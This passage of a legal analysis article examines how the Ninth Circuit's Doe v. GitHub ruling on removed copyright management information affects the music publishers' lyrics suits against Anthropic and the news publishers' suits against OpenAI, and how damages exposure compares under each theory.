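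The removal claim is also worth less to these authors than it would be to programmers or to Beaulier, because the authors can sue for infringement. In one of the four suits, 60 plaintiffs led by the novelist Jacqueline Winspear list 232 registered works. If each work counts as one violation, statutory damages for removal would be between $580,000 and $5.8 million. For infringement, the minimum would be lower, at $174,000 ($750 per work), but the maximum, for wilful infringement, would be $34.8 million ($150,000 per work).

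## What does the ruling change for the music publishers suing Anthropic?

The ruling weakens the part of the publishers' claim over removed copyright notices that depends on Claude's answers, but it has much less effect on the part about training data. The publishers allege that Anthropic deliberately chose software that deleted the notices from web pages of song lyrics. Unlike the GitHub programmers, they raised the training-data argument early and kept it in the case. The claim was before Judge Eumi Lee when the Ninth Circuit ruled, and her decision could be among the first to apply the ruling to the removal of copyright notices from training data.

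### The claim before the ruling

Concord, Universal, ABKCO and several related companies sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in October 2023. They alleged that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude repeated the lyrics to users. They also brought a removal claim, which Anthropic (2024) split into a "training-based" part and an "output-based" part in its first motion to dismiss.

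Lee dismissed both parts on March 26, 2025 but let the publishers amend them. The publishers had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed CMI from their songs or had the knowledge required for the distribution claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that some of Claude's answers also included credits, which weakened the claim.

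A month later the publishers filed an amended complaint with much more detail about software. Lee summarises it in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Anthropic's founders had allegedly compared two tools for extracting text from web pages, jusText and Newspaper. In the complaint's example, jusText kept a page's footnotes, copyright owner's name and "© 2019" notice, while Newspaper deleted all three. The complaint quoted someone calling this "a significant improvement". The founders allegedly chose Newspaper because it was better at removing CMI.

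The publishers also alleged that some of Anthropic's founders knew that language models memorise and repeat a great deal of their training data. They cited the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that several of the founders had worked on. The publishers argued that if Anthropic had left the notices in, Claude would have repeated them along with the lyrics.

Anthropic moved to dismiss again, arguing that its choice of Newspaper showed at most a "desire to remove CMI", not the reason for removing it. It did not dispute at that stage that the publishers had adequately alleged intentional removal.

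On October 6, 2025, Lee let the claim proceed. She inferred that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know that deleting the notices would conceal its own infringement, and compared the publishers' allegations to those Judge Chhabria had accepted in *Kadrey v. Meta* seven months earlier. Anthropic had relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, but Lee said the allegations in that case were conclusory and concerned infringement by ChatGPT's users. She did not decide whether the missing notices also concealed infringement by Claude's users.

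Her inference was reasonable for a motion to dismiss, but the evidence behind it is ambiguous. Newspaper deleted the footnotes as well as the notice, so an engineer who only wanted clean text would also have preferred it and might have called it a significant improvement.

### The motions over 499 lyrics

On March 23, 2026, the publishers asked Lee for summary judgment on infringement. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argued that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 499 songs for training, that Claude reproduced them, and that neither was fair use. They did not ask for judgment on the removal claim.

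In its motion for summary judgment, filed on April 20, Anthropic argued that the publishers had not shown any removal of copyright management information (CMI). It also argued that training was fair use and that, if Claude's answers infringe, the direct infringers are the people who ask for lyrics, not Anthropic (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

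The night before, the publishers had dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. Partly because of this, Lee paused the case for 90 days and moved the hearing from July 15 to October 21 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days*, 2026). Without that delay, the parties would have argued the motions two months before the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub*.

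Anthropic filed its last brief on September 8. On September 17, the day after the ruling, it sent Lee a "statement of recent decision", a notice to a judge about a new precedent. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic said the ruling was relevant to the DMCA arguments in both sides' briefs and offered to file a short supplement. There seem to be no public reports of a response from the publishers.

### What the ruling does to the claim about outputs

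Claude would leave out CMI if it gave a user a song's full lyrics without the songwriter's name or the copyright notice. In October 2025 Anthropic did not contest that Claude's answers left out CMI. Lee therefore treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had distributed lyrics without CMI, and considered only what the company knew.

If the publishers had only Claude's answers as evidence, *Doe v. GitHub* would now defeat their removal claim, even if the lyrics in those answers matched the originals word for word.

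But Lee had also relied on what happened before training. As she described the allegations, Anthropic removed the notices from its datasets and then distributed the lyrics through Claude, knowing that the removal would help conceal its infringement. The publishers can therefore still use the earlier removal, an argument the programmers had forfeited, to support a claim about outputs. The third prohibition in Section 1202(b) does not expressly require the defendant to distribute the same copy that lost the CMI.

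An example supports the publishers' reading. Someone tears the title page out of a songbook, photocopies the rest and sells the photocopies. The photocopies never had a title page, but it would be strange if that let the seller escape the third prohibition.

Anthropic could respond that a photocopier reproduces one particular book, whereas Claude may have learned a popular song from hundreds of web pages, some of which kept their notices. It could also quote the Ninth Circuit's description of a model's answers as "new works". This is a real difficulty for the publishers, but Lee also has to decide whether the same answers infringe copyright. If she held that Claude had copied a lyric, it would be awkward for her to also call the answer a new work.

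The argument is strongest for lyrics that Claude reproduces exactly. The publishers also complain about distorted versions and about new lyrics that Claude writes as substitutes, but a newly written lyric seems to have no copyright management information (CMI) to lose.

Anthropic's argument that users are responsible for the copies Claude makes affects this part of the claim too. If the argument succeeds, Anthropic can say that it did not distribute the copies. But the users would then be infringing, and the missing notices might help to conceal that. Lee left that theory open in October 2025. The publishers' decision to drop their claims over users' infringement does not necessarily rule it out, because a removal claim does not require the defendant to be liable for the infringement that the removal conceals.

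### What it does to the claim about training data

The ruling is much less useful to Anthropic here. If the publishers can prove that the Newspaper tool deleted copyright notices from saved pages of their lyrics, they will probably satisfy the test that the programmers failed.

Anthropic's filings in another case suggest that it sees the difference between claims about outputs and claims about training. BMG, a music company that sued Anthropic in March 2026 over 493 compositions, also has a removal claim before Lee. In October, Anthropic asked her to dismiss it. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that the company cited *Doe v. GitHub* against the claim about outputs. On training, Anthropic argued that BMG had not plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed CMI from BMG's compositions or had the required knowledge. The training arguments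 are about BMG's complaint, and Anthropic could have made them before September.

The more serious threat to the publishers' training claim is Anthropic's argument that they lack evidence. In the motion quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026), Anthropic said that after almost two years of discovery the publishers "have not identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI". This is harder to answer than the argument Lee rejected in 2025, because the publishers can no longer rely on their allegations.

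To answer it, the publishers would need to follow individual songs through Anthropic's data. This may be possible for some songs. Common Crawl, one of the datasets that Anthropic allegedly used, is a public archive of web pages, and anyone can download Newspaper. An expert could find an archived page with the lyrics and a copyright notice, run Newspaper on it, and see whether the notice disappears. The publishers would still need to connect the experiment to Anthropic, for instance with records showing that the company processed that page with the same settings.

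The publishers' claim is harder to prove for the Pile, another dataset named in the complaint. The research group EleutherAI assembled it, so some copyright notices may already have been missing when Anthropic downloaded it.

The publishers also need to prove the link to infringement. Their summary judgment argument that Anthropic wanted Claude to reproduce lyrics could help. In August, they said Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could output verbatim copies and substitutes, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They were arguing about fair use, but the same evidence would make concealment more plausible, because a company that expects its chatbot to produce lyrics has more reason to care whether a copyright notice appears below them.

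Anthropic replied that it had collected essentially all the text publicly available on the internet and had not sought out lyrics (PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026)). If so, it probably chose Newspaper to clean billions of pages of every kind, so the loss of copyright notices from lyrics pages looks more like a side effect.

### The October hearings

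Lee heard the summary judgment motions on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the argument that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be too, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. She was less sympathetic at another hearing on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs. As of early December, no decision on the motions seems to be public.

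The judge's fair use ruling could affect the removal claim more than *Doe v. GitHub* does. If she follows Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey*, a finding that all of Anthropic's copying was fair use would mean that Anthropic itself committed no infringement for the missing notices to conceal.

A split decision would be better for the publishers, with Lee finding that training was fair use but that Claude infringed when it reproduced whole lyrics. The publishers could then argue that deleting notices from the training data helped conceal the infringement in Claude's answers. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not make that argument, because Llama did not reproduce their books at length. Lee's questions about categories of outputs therefore matter to the removal claim too, even if she was asking only about fair use.

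### The second suit

The same publishers sued again on January 28, 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. They had learned from the book authors' case against Anthropic that the company had allegedly torrented pirated books, and they wanted to sue over the songbooks and sheet music among them. The new suit includes a piracy claim that they could not add to the first one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). It also names two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann.

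The publishers want more than $3 billion, which is about what they would get if a court awarded the maximum for wilful infringement on all 20,517 works (20,517 × $150,000 = $3.08 billion). If each song counts as one violation, statutory damages for the removal claim would be between $51 million and $513 million.

The second suit does include a removal claim. It accuses Anthropic of removing CMI from lyrics during training and distributing the lyrics without it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). On August 3, Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss that claim in full, along with the infringement claim over Claude's answers. It said the complaint contained no example of an infringing answer. It did not ask her to dismiss the claims over torrenting or training.

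Anthropic's main argument against the removal claim was that Section 1202(b) covers only removal from a complete work. The publishers own musical compositions, which include both music and lyrics, and Anthropic said they had not alleged that it ever possessed the full compositions.

The Ninth Circuit's test does not settle this point, since Anthropic could argue that a lyrics page copies only part of a protected work. That reading seems too strict, because it would let someone strip the author's name from half a novel without violating the section. The argument also applies poorly to pirated songbooks, which normally print the music with the words. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that the publishers called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges" that misstate the law.

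On November 4 Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the whole removal claim, so she may well have done so. There seem to be no public reports on whether she did, or whether she relied on *Doe v. GitHub*, which the Ninth Circuit issued after the publishers had filed their opposition. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about the ruling's effect. Lee could have dismissed the removal claim for lack of detail, as she did in the first suit, where the publishers overcame the dismissal by adding the allegations about Newspaper.

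If the publishers have to replead the removal claim, *Doe v. GitHub* gives them a reason to lead with the training data. They would do best to identify a songbook or lyrics page that Anthropic downloaded, the copyright notice on it, and the software that deleted the notice. An example of Claude reproducing the same song would help show what the deletion concealed, and would answer Anthropic's complaint that the publishers have no examples.

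Other music companies are also still pursuing removal claims. In October 2026, after the ruling, another one sued Anthropic, alleging that it had pirated songs and removed their CMI to train Claude (Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*). Lee will hear Anthropic's motion to dismiss in BMG's case on February 24, 2027, and she may first address *Doe v. GitHub* there if she has not ruled on the 499 lyrics by then.

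## What does the ruling change for news publishers suing in New York?

The ruling changes less for news publishers in New York than for many plaintiffs in California. It does not bind New York judges, and the removal claims still before them concern training data, which the Ninth Circuit did not consider. Those judges must follow the Second Circuit, which on December 4, 2026 let two publishers pursue that kind of claim against OpenAI. OpenAI can still cite the Ninth Circuit's reading of "remove or alter", but its other defences in New York are probably more dangerous to the publishers.

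Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York is overseeing most of the suits as a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles similar cases up to trial. Five are well advanced. Their plaintiffs are *The New York Times*, a group of newspapers led by the New York *Daily News*, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that they are suing over 10.8 million works.

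The publishers want statutory damages for each article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). At the minimum of $2,500 per article, proving a removal for all 10.8 million articles would bring them at least $27 billion. They are unlikely to prove nearly that many, but even 1% would cost OpenAI at least $270 million.

### The claims that survived in New York

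Judge Jed Rakoff was the first in New York to let a removal claim against OpenAI proceed. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles, copyright notices and terms of use from its articles while preparing them for training. According to Rakoff's *Opinion and Order* (2025), The Intercept named two text extraction tools that OpenAI had allegedly used, Dragnet and Newspaper. The music publishers say Anthropic chose Newspaper because it deleted copyright notices.

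Rakoff allowed The Intercept's claim under the first prohibition in Section 1202(b), on removing CMI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports that he dismissed the claim under the third prohibition, on distributing works without their CMI. That claim concerned articles that OpenAI had allegedly passed to Microsoft. He also dismissed every claim against Microsoft, with prejudice.

For standing, the Supreme Court requires an injury that resembles one courts have long recognised, and Rakoff thought the loss of CMI qualified. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. Open AI Inc* (2025) quotes his view that The Intercept's injury involved "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". The right to keep CMI attached is fairly new, but Rakoff considered it part of the same effort to give authors a reason to create.

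Stein ruled on the suits by the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and CIR on March 26, 2025, and gave his reasons in April (Southern District of New York, 2025). He found that all three had standing. He then examined two elements of the claim against OpenAI, intentional removal and the link to infringement, and found that the *Daily News* group and CIR had alleged enough to proceed but the *Times* had not.

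Microsoft did better than OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025) reports that Stein dismissed the claims under the first prohibition against Microsoft in all three suits, because the publishers had not alleged that Microsoft itself removed anything. Stein let the publishers amend their complaints, and the *Times* has since renewed its claim against OpenAI in a new complaint.

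Ziff Davis sued later and also got past a motion to dismiss. In December 2025, Stein let its removal claim go ahead but rejected its separate DMCA claim that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention*, 2025).

All five publishers therefore had a claim under the first prohibition at the start of summer 2026. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes these claims as concerning the "processing phase" of training, when OpenAI converts web pages into plain text. A New York judge could accept everything the Ninth Circuit said about Copilot's outputs and still send such a claim to a jury.

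### Raw Story sues over training data alone

Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024. They relied entirely on the input theory and did not allege infringement. Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, saw this as a tactic to avoid a fight over fair use.

It left the publishers with a standing problem. They could not allege that ChatGPT had actually reproduced or spread their articles without CMI, which Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) calls "the core of a Section 1202 claim". Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit on November 7, 2024. Congress can sometimes require courts to recognise a harm they used to ignore, but McMahon did not think Section 1202(b) did so for articles that a developer only used in training. She left open whether "another statute or legal theory" might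 help the publishers.

Two weeks later, Rakoff let The Intercept proceed with a similar claim. Raw Story and AlterNet responded by drafting a new complaint. Raw Story Media (2025) described it to McMahon as largely identical to the one Rakoff had accepted, apart from an added argument that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself from their work. McMahon refused to let them file it.

The case then moved to Stein, who had found standing in the *Times* litigation. Raw Story Media complained to him that all the other plaintiffs in the consolidated cases had survived challenges to their standing on these claims, but in June 2025 he declined to reopen the case. The publishers had asked him to set aside a final judgment, and Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the rule they relied on allows this only in "extraordinary circumstances". The Intercept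 therefore still had a claim before Stein, but Raw Story did not, even though their allegations were nearly the same.

### The Second Circuit revives the suit

Raw Story and AlterNet appealed in July 2025, asking the Second Circuit to decide whether their injury was close enough to a historically recognised one. If it was not, they wanted discovery into whether OpenAI had disseminated their articles (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

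At oral argument on March 18, 2026, Judges Richard Wesley and Dennis Jacobs, who sat with Judge Eunice Lee, were highly sceptical of OpenAI's claim that the publishers had alleged no injury, according to *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that one judge was surprised when OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether the company's system duplicated the articles while allegedly removing their CMI.

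On December 4, the court revived the suit by two votes to one. Faisal reports that Wesley, writing for the majority, found that the publishers had standing because they alleged that removing CMI itself involved making unauthorised copies of their articles.

The majority's approach avoids much of the difficulty that *TransUnion v. Ramirez* creates for claims about private data. Data that stays private may not harm anyone's reputation, but private copying can still infringe copyright. A publisher that secretly prints 1,000 copies of someone's novel has infringed the author's right to reproduce it, even if the copies are still in a warehouse.

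The publishers had also argued for a broader rule, that removing CMI is itself an injury. The majority left that question "for another day". Rakoff, Stein and Judge Chhabria in California have all taken views of standing that favour plaintiffs on this point, but no appeals court has yet endorsed the rule in a suit over AI training data.

#### Was Jacobs right to dissent?

Jacobs dissented, although he had doubted OpenAI's position in March. In his view, the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm even if the CMI had stayed attached.

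He has a point. Suppose that OpenAI saves the Oregon newspaper's page about speed bumps and then runs a program that writes the main text, without the byline, to a second file. The newspaper can complain that it did not authorise the second copy. Its complaint about copying would be just as strong if the program had kept the byline and nobody had removed anything.

Whether this should defeat standing depends on what counts as the act that injured the newspaper. If the act was the whole extraction, which copied the article and dropped the byline in one operation, that act caused the copying. If it was only the loss of the byline, the newspaper has to explain how that loss harmed it, a question the majority left open. The majority's approach seems reasonable at the complaint stage, when the publishers have not seen the software and cannot say whether copying and byline removal were separate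 steps. It would be less convincing if discovery showed that OpenAI first copied the articles in full and deleted the bylines later.

### How the two appeals courts compare

| | Ninth Circuit, *Doe v. GitHub* | Second Circuit, *Raw Story v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Theory the court considered | Output theory | Input theory |
| Injury that gave plaintiffs standing | A risk that Copilot will reproduce their code without credit | Unauthorised copies that OpenAI allegedly made while extracting text |
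| Does the conduct violate Section 1202(b)? | No, if nobody removed CMI from an existing copy | Not decided |
| Does stripping training data violate it? | Not considered, because the programmers forfeited the argument | Not decided |
| Result | The removal claim is over | The publishers may amend their complaint |

The two decisions do not conflict, so a later court could follow both. The California court ruled for OpenAI on what counts as removing copyright management information, while the New York court ruled against it on who has standing to sue.

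Raw Story and AlterNet allege copying that has already happened, so they have a better basis for seeking damages than the programmers in Doe v. GitHub, who mostly feared future copying. A plaintiff in California suing over a private training copy can now cite the Second Circuit on standing, although a California judge doesn't have to follow it.

Open-source programmers would find the Second Circuit's reasoning harder to use than publishers would. The majority relied on the fact that the publishers never authorised the copies, whereas an open-source licence lets anyone copy the code if they keep the notices. A programmer could plausibly argue that a copy without the notices falls outside the licence and is therefore unauthorised, but this depends on the licence's wording.

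Neither Faisal's nor Raw Story's report on the December decision mentions *Doe v. GitHub*, so they don't show whether the Second Circuit cited the case. The court might have discussed the Ninth Circuit's finding on standing, but it did not need to discuss what "remove or alter" means because it was not deciding whether OpenAI had violated the statute.

### OpenAI's defences in the five advanced suits

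OpenAI, Microsoft and the five publishers filed for summary judgment on September 4, 2026, twelve days before the Ninth Circuit ruled, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). OpenAI gave Stein three reasons to reject the removal claims, none of which depends on the argument that later won in *Doe v. GitHub*.

#### Fair use

OpenAI first makes Chhabria's argument from *Kadrey v. Meta* that removing CMI for a fair use does not assist infringement. OpenAI calls text extraction "an essential step of the pretraining process". Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from its main body of text.

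This could backfire if Stein decides that training was not fair use. The publishers say that text extraction facilitated training, and they could then quote OpenAI's description of extraction as essential to an infringing process. OpenAI would have to answer that it needed to extract the text but did not need to lose the bylines. That distinction is sensible but awkward for OpenAI, which also says that losing the bylines was just part of extraction.

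#### Intent

OpenAI also argues that it never meant to remove CMI. It says that a raw web page is thousands of lines of code, with the author and title scattered among hundreds or thousands of fields that most people could not read, and that a model trained on such data would mostly produce more of it. OpenAI therefore wrote scripts to extract the block of ordinary language from each page. If a byline is missing, OpenAI argues, the scripts failed to pick it up.

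The publishers might reply that OpenAI knew what its scripts would leave out. OpenAI says that knowledge is not enough, and points out that a 1995 bill would have prohibited "knowingly" removing CMI, whereas the law Congress passed says "intentionally". The statute also refers to knowledge when it describes the link between removing CMI and infringement, which suggests that Congress chose the two words deliberately.

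OpenAI's best precedent on this point is *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, because it comes from the Second Circuit and binds Stein. In February 2026 the court rejected a photographer's CMI claims against the image platform but revived another part of his case (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Revives Photographer's Shutterstock Suit For DMCA Safe Harbor Questions*, 2026). Shutterstock had stripped the metadata from every picture users uploaded, but the evidence suggested that it did so mainly to avoid computer viruses and protect personal information, "and not for any reason related to infringement".

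*McGucken* helps OpenAI more in New York than *Doe v. GitHub* does, but it does not fit the company's argument perfectly. Shutterstock clearly meant to delete the metadata but had no reason connected with infringement, so the quoted passage may bear more on the second kind of knowledge than on intentional removal. Nobody had rebutted Shutterstock's reasons, but the news publishers dispute OpenAI's account. According to PayAuthors, they argued in a 76-page brief filed on October 23 that OpenAI's extractors were designed to strip CMI. The public version is partly redacted, and the full version is under seal.

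#### Concealment

The third dispute is over whether OpenAI had reason to know that the missing CMI would conceal infringement. Like the music publishers suing Anthropic, the news publishers argue that the model would otherwise have repeated the credits along with the text. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats articles. Its figures include:

- An expert for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' works, or about one in every 830,000 conversations.
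- The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates in their analyses.
- Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis tried to force models to repeat articles, using more than 250 million prompts. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

These numbers help OpenAI but don't settle the matter, partly because 2.6% of 10.8 million works would be about 280,000 articles. The three groups own only part of that total, and the prompts were nothing like ordinary use, but there could still be many partial copies.

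The conversations also show how ChatGPT behaved after OpenAI had added safeguards and trained its models to refuse requests for copied articles. Section 1202(b) concerns what OpenAI had grounds to know earlier, when it removed the CMI. Later improvements would not change that if its engineers expected early models to repeat a lot of text, but the publishers have a serious problem if the engineers expected very little repetition.

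OpenAI also says that when ChatGPT did repeat an article, the user could usually tell where it came from. Its expert examined 68 alleged examples from 108 million conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious in 63. To get the forced examples, the publishers' experts had to put a title, an author or part of the article into the prompt, so they already knew what they were copying. This is a fair criticism of evidence gathered that way, but it has little bearing on a user who asks a general question and receives several paragraphs from an article they have never seen.

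The publishers' weakest point seems to be that they ran no experiment. OpenAI says the publishers' experts assumed that a model trained on articles with bylines would print accurate bylines beside the copied text, but neither tested this nor cited a study that did. If OpenAI's description of the evidence is right, Stein could reject the concealment theory without deciding anything new about the statute.

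### How OpenAI could use "remove or alter"

OpenAI did not argue in its September motion that "remove" excludes leaving CMI out of an extracted file. It assumed for the sake of argument that the publishers' articles carried CMI and that the scripts did not always capture it. Judges often refuse to consider an argument that a party leaves out of its opening brief, though an appeals court decision issued twelve days later is a good excuse for raising one late. OpenAI could avoid this problem in *Raw Story*, where it will be responding to a new complaint.

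OpenAI would probably argue that its scripts did not remove CMI from an existing copy, as the Ninth Circuit requires, because they only copied part of each saved page to a new file. To accept this, Stein would have to qualify his earlier ruling, which let the *Daily News* group and CIR proceed on the theory that CMI was intentionally removed during data preparation. Rakoff let The Intercept proceed on the same theory. OpenAI's scripts, unlike Copilot, also started from an existing copy of each article.

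The Second Circuit's decision could help both sides. The majority found it at least plausible that text extraction makes copies of the publishers' articles, which makes it difficult for OpenAI to describe the extracted text as a new work. But the publishers have standing because extraction allegedly created a further copy. OpenAI could therefore argue that their real complaint is that it made an incomplete copy, and that the remedy for that is an infringement suit.

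The publishers' best answer is that one act can be both copying and removal. If someone covers the author's name with a strip of paper and photocopies the page, they have made a new copy, and most people would say they also removed the name. This answer is probably right, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to address such a case, and OpenAI can fairly say that the court's wording leaves the point open.

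*Doe v. GitHub* would be much more useful to OpenAI if the publishers tried to base a removal claim on ChatGPT's answers alone. The ruling is not binding in New York, but it is a considered, unanimous decision by three appeals judges, and the publishers would have to give Stein a good reason to reject it. They mostly avoid this issue in their current claims, where they use ChatGPT's answers to show what the earlier removal concealed and do not allege that the removal happened when ChatGPT wrote them.

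### What happens next in Raw Story

The Second Circuit ordered the trial court to let Raw Story and AlterNet amend their complaint. Once they do, OpenAI can move to dismiss on the merits, and it previewed some of its arguments when it opposed the amendment in December 2024. OpenAI (2024) said that the publishers had not adequately alleged the required knowledge, questioned whether the statute allowed them to sue, and argued that removing CMI from a dataset the public never sees conceals nothing.

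The publishers have a good chance of surviving such a motion if they file something close to their earlier draft, since Rakoff accepted a largely identical complaint. But they are more than a year behind the other publishers, who have finished most of their discovery and are waiting for rulings on summary judgment. Stein had not ruled by early November, according to Rijo, and no decision seems to be public as of early December.

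If Stein rules first on the five advanced suits, his decision may largely determine the outcome of Raw Story's suit. Raw Story and AlterNet are not parties to those motions, so they could offer their own evidence. But they would be asking the same judge to reach a different conclusion about text extraction by the same company.

A finding that training was fair use would be a particular problem for the publishers. They left infringement out of their complaint, apparently to avoid this defence, and then won their appeal because OpenAI had allegedly copied their articles without permission. OpenAI could argue that lawful copying injured nobody, so the publishers no longer have standing. That argument might fail, because courts usually assume that a plaintiff's legal theory is correct when deciding whether the plaintiff may sue. Even then, OpenAI could rely on fair use as a defence to the removal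 claim itself.

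## Did the ruling clear a major hurdle for AI developers, as commentators said?

The ruling only partly cleared a major hurdle for AI developers. In the nine states of the Ninth Circuit, developers now have a strong defence against claims that a model's answers violate Section 1202(b) just because they lack credits. This could spare them large damages, since the amount could have grown with every answer. But the ruling did not make it lawful to train models on copyrighted work, and the largest claims over removed credits now in court concern training data.

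### Who praised the ruling, and who played it down?

Several commentators said something close to this, though no single one seems to have originated the description of the ruling as a major hurdle cleared. On the day of the decision, Mullin wrote for EFF that internet users and programmers had "a big win". Two days later, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, called the ruling a "significant legal win" for GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. CCIA went furthest, writing in a headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI Training".

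Two of these three commentators had asked for the result they praised. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had filed one brief supporting the companies, and CCIA had filed another with the Chamber of Progress. CCIA represents technology companies, some of which could have faced similar claims. EFF, by contrast, has long opposed broad readings of copyright law, whoever benefits.

Mullin's account also makes the result look easier than it was. Mullin writes that the programmers complained of new code that was "similar to theirs", but Miller records that they also alleged "identical copies". Verbatim copying without the author's name is a much more serious complaint than similarity, since few people think a programmer should have to credit everyone whose code resembles their own.

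Fenwick, a law firm that lists AI among the industries it serves, came closer to the court's reasoning in *Nothing to Remove*, subtitled "Ninth Circuit Holds Copilot Creates New Code, Not Stripped Copies". But the subtitle is still slightly too strong, because the court made no finding of its own about how Copilot works.

Law360, which writes for lawyers, summarised the decision as a procedural one: the programmers had not properly raised the input theory. That summary is probably the most useful one for a lawyer with a similar case, because it shows the need to challenge the use of training data from the start.

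Open-source organisations reacted more calmly than the headline about worried developers suggests. Duane O'Brien is executive director of the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that decides which licences count as open source. He told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had "answered a narrow question about one provision of the DMCA". Karen Sandler is an attorney who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects and enforces some of their licences. She said, "It's very easy to overread this decision."

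O'Brien and Sandler have an interest in playing down the ruling, because their organisations need companies to take open-source licences seriously. Companies might ignore those licences if they thought the ruling allowed it. But the opinion supports what O'Brien and Sandler say about the decision's scope.

The Authors Guild, the News/Media Alliance and the other rightsholders' groups that had backed the programmers got part of what they wanted, since the Ninth Circuit did not require identical copies. According to STM, a scientific publishers' association and one of the groups, their brief had also argued that requiring identical copies conflicts with treaties the United States has signed. That argument would probably not have saved the programmers' claim about outputs, because the WIPO Copyright Treaty also refers to people who "remove or alter" information.

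The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, publishes a monthly review of copyright news. Its September edition, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (Kim, 2026), began with bills in Congress.

### How much money did the ruling save developers?

In *Doe v. GitHub* itself, the ruling spared the companies a possible order to make Copilot include credits. It didn't save them any damages, because the programmers had long since dropped their $9 billion demand and wanted only an injunction.

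GitHub might have found it hard to comply with such an order. The same short function can appear in thousands of GitHub projects under different names and licences, so GitHub would have needed a way to decide whom to credit. Detecting matches would probably have been easier, since Copilot already had an optional filter to block suggestions that matched public code.

Other developers benefit mainly because damages for outputs no longer threaten to grow with use. Suppose a chatbot shows the same newspaper article, without its byline, to 1,000 users. The newspaper's statutory damages would differ greatly between the two kinds of claim:

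- **Infringement:** one award for the article, normally between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.
- **Output theory, if each answer is one violation:** 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million at the minimum, and $25 million at the maximum.

The difference arises because copyright law allows one statutory award per work, however many times the defendant copied it, while Section 1203 sets damages for each violation. A court might have refused to count every answer as a separate violation, but a developer could not be sure it would.

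Even very rare copying could have become expensive. CCIA pointed out in its 2025 brief that generative AI services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day. OpenAI's expert in the New York litigation found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the news publishers' works in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If services together answered 300 million queries a day, that rate would produce 360 copies daily, or about 131,000 a year. At $2,500 each, the minimum damages would be about $330 million a year for the works of five groups of publishers.

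This rough estimate is probably too high, because one conversation can contain many queries, some of the copies might include credits, and the publishers would have to prove both kinds of knowledge for every violation. Trial judges in California had also rejected claims by novelists and artists about outputs well before September 2026. So the ruling removed a risk that developers had mostly avoided, but that an appeals court could have revived at any time.

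AI developers still face legal risk over training data. The news publishers' multibillion-dollar claim in New York is about what OpenAI deleted before training, so *Doe v. GitHub* gives OpenAI little protection against that claim.

### Did the ruling save AI training?

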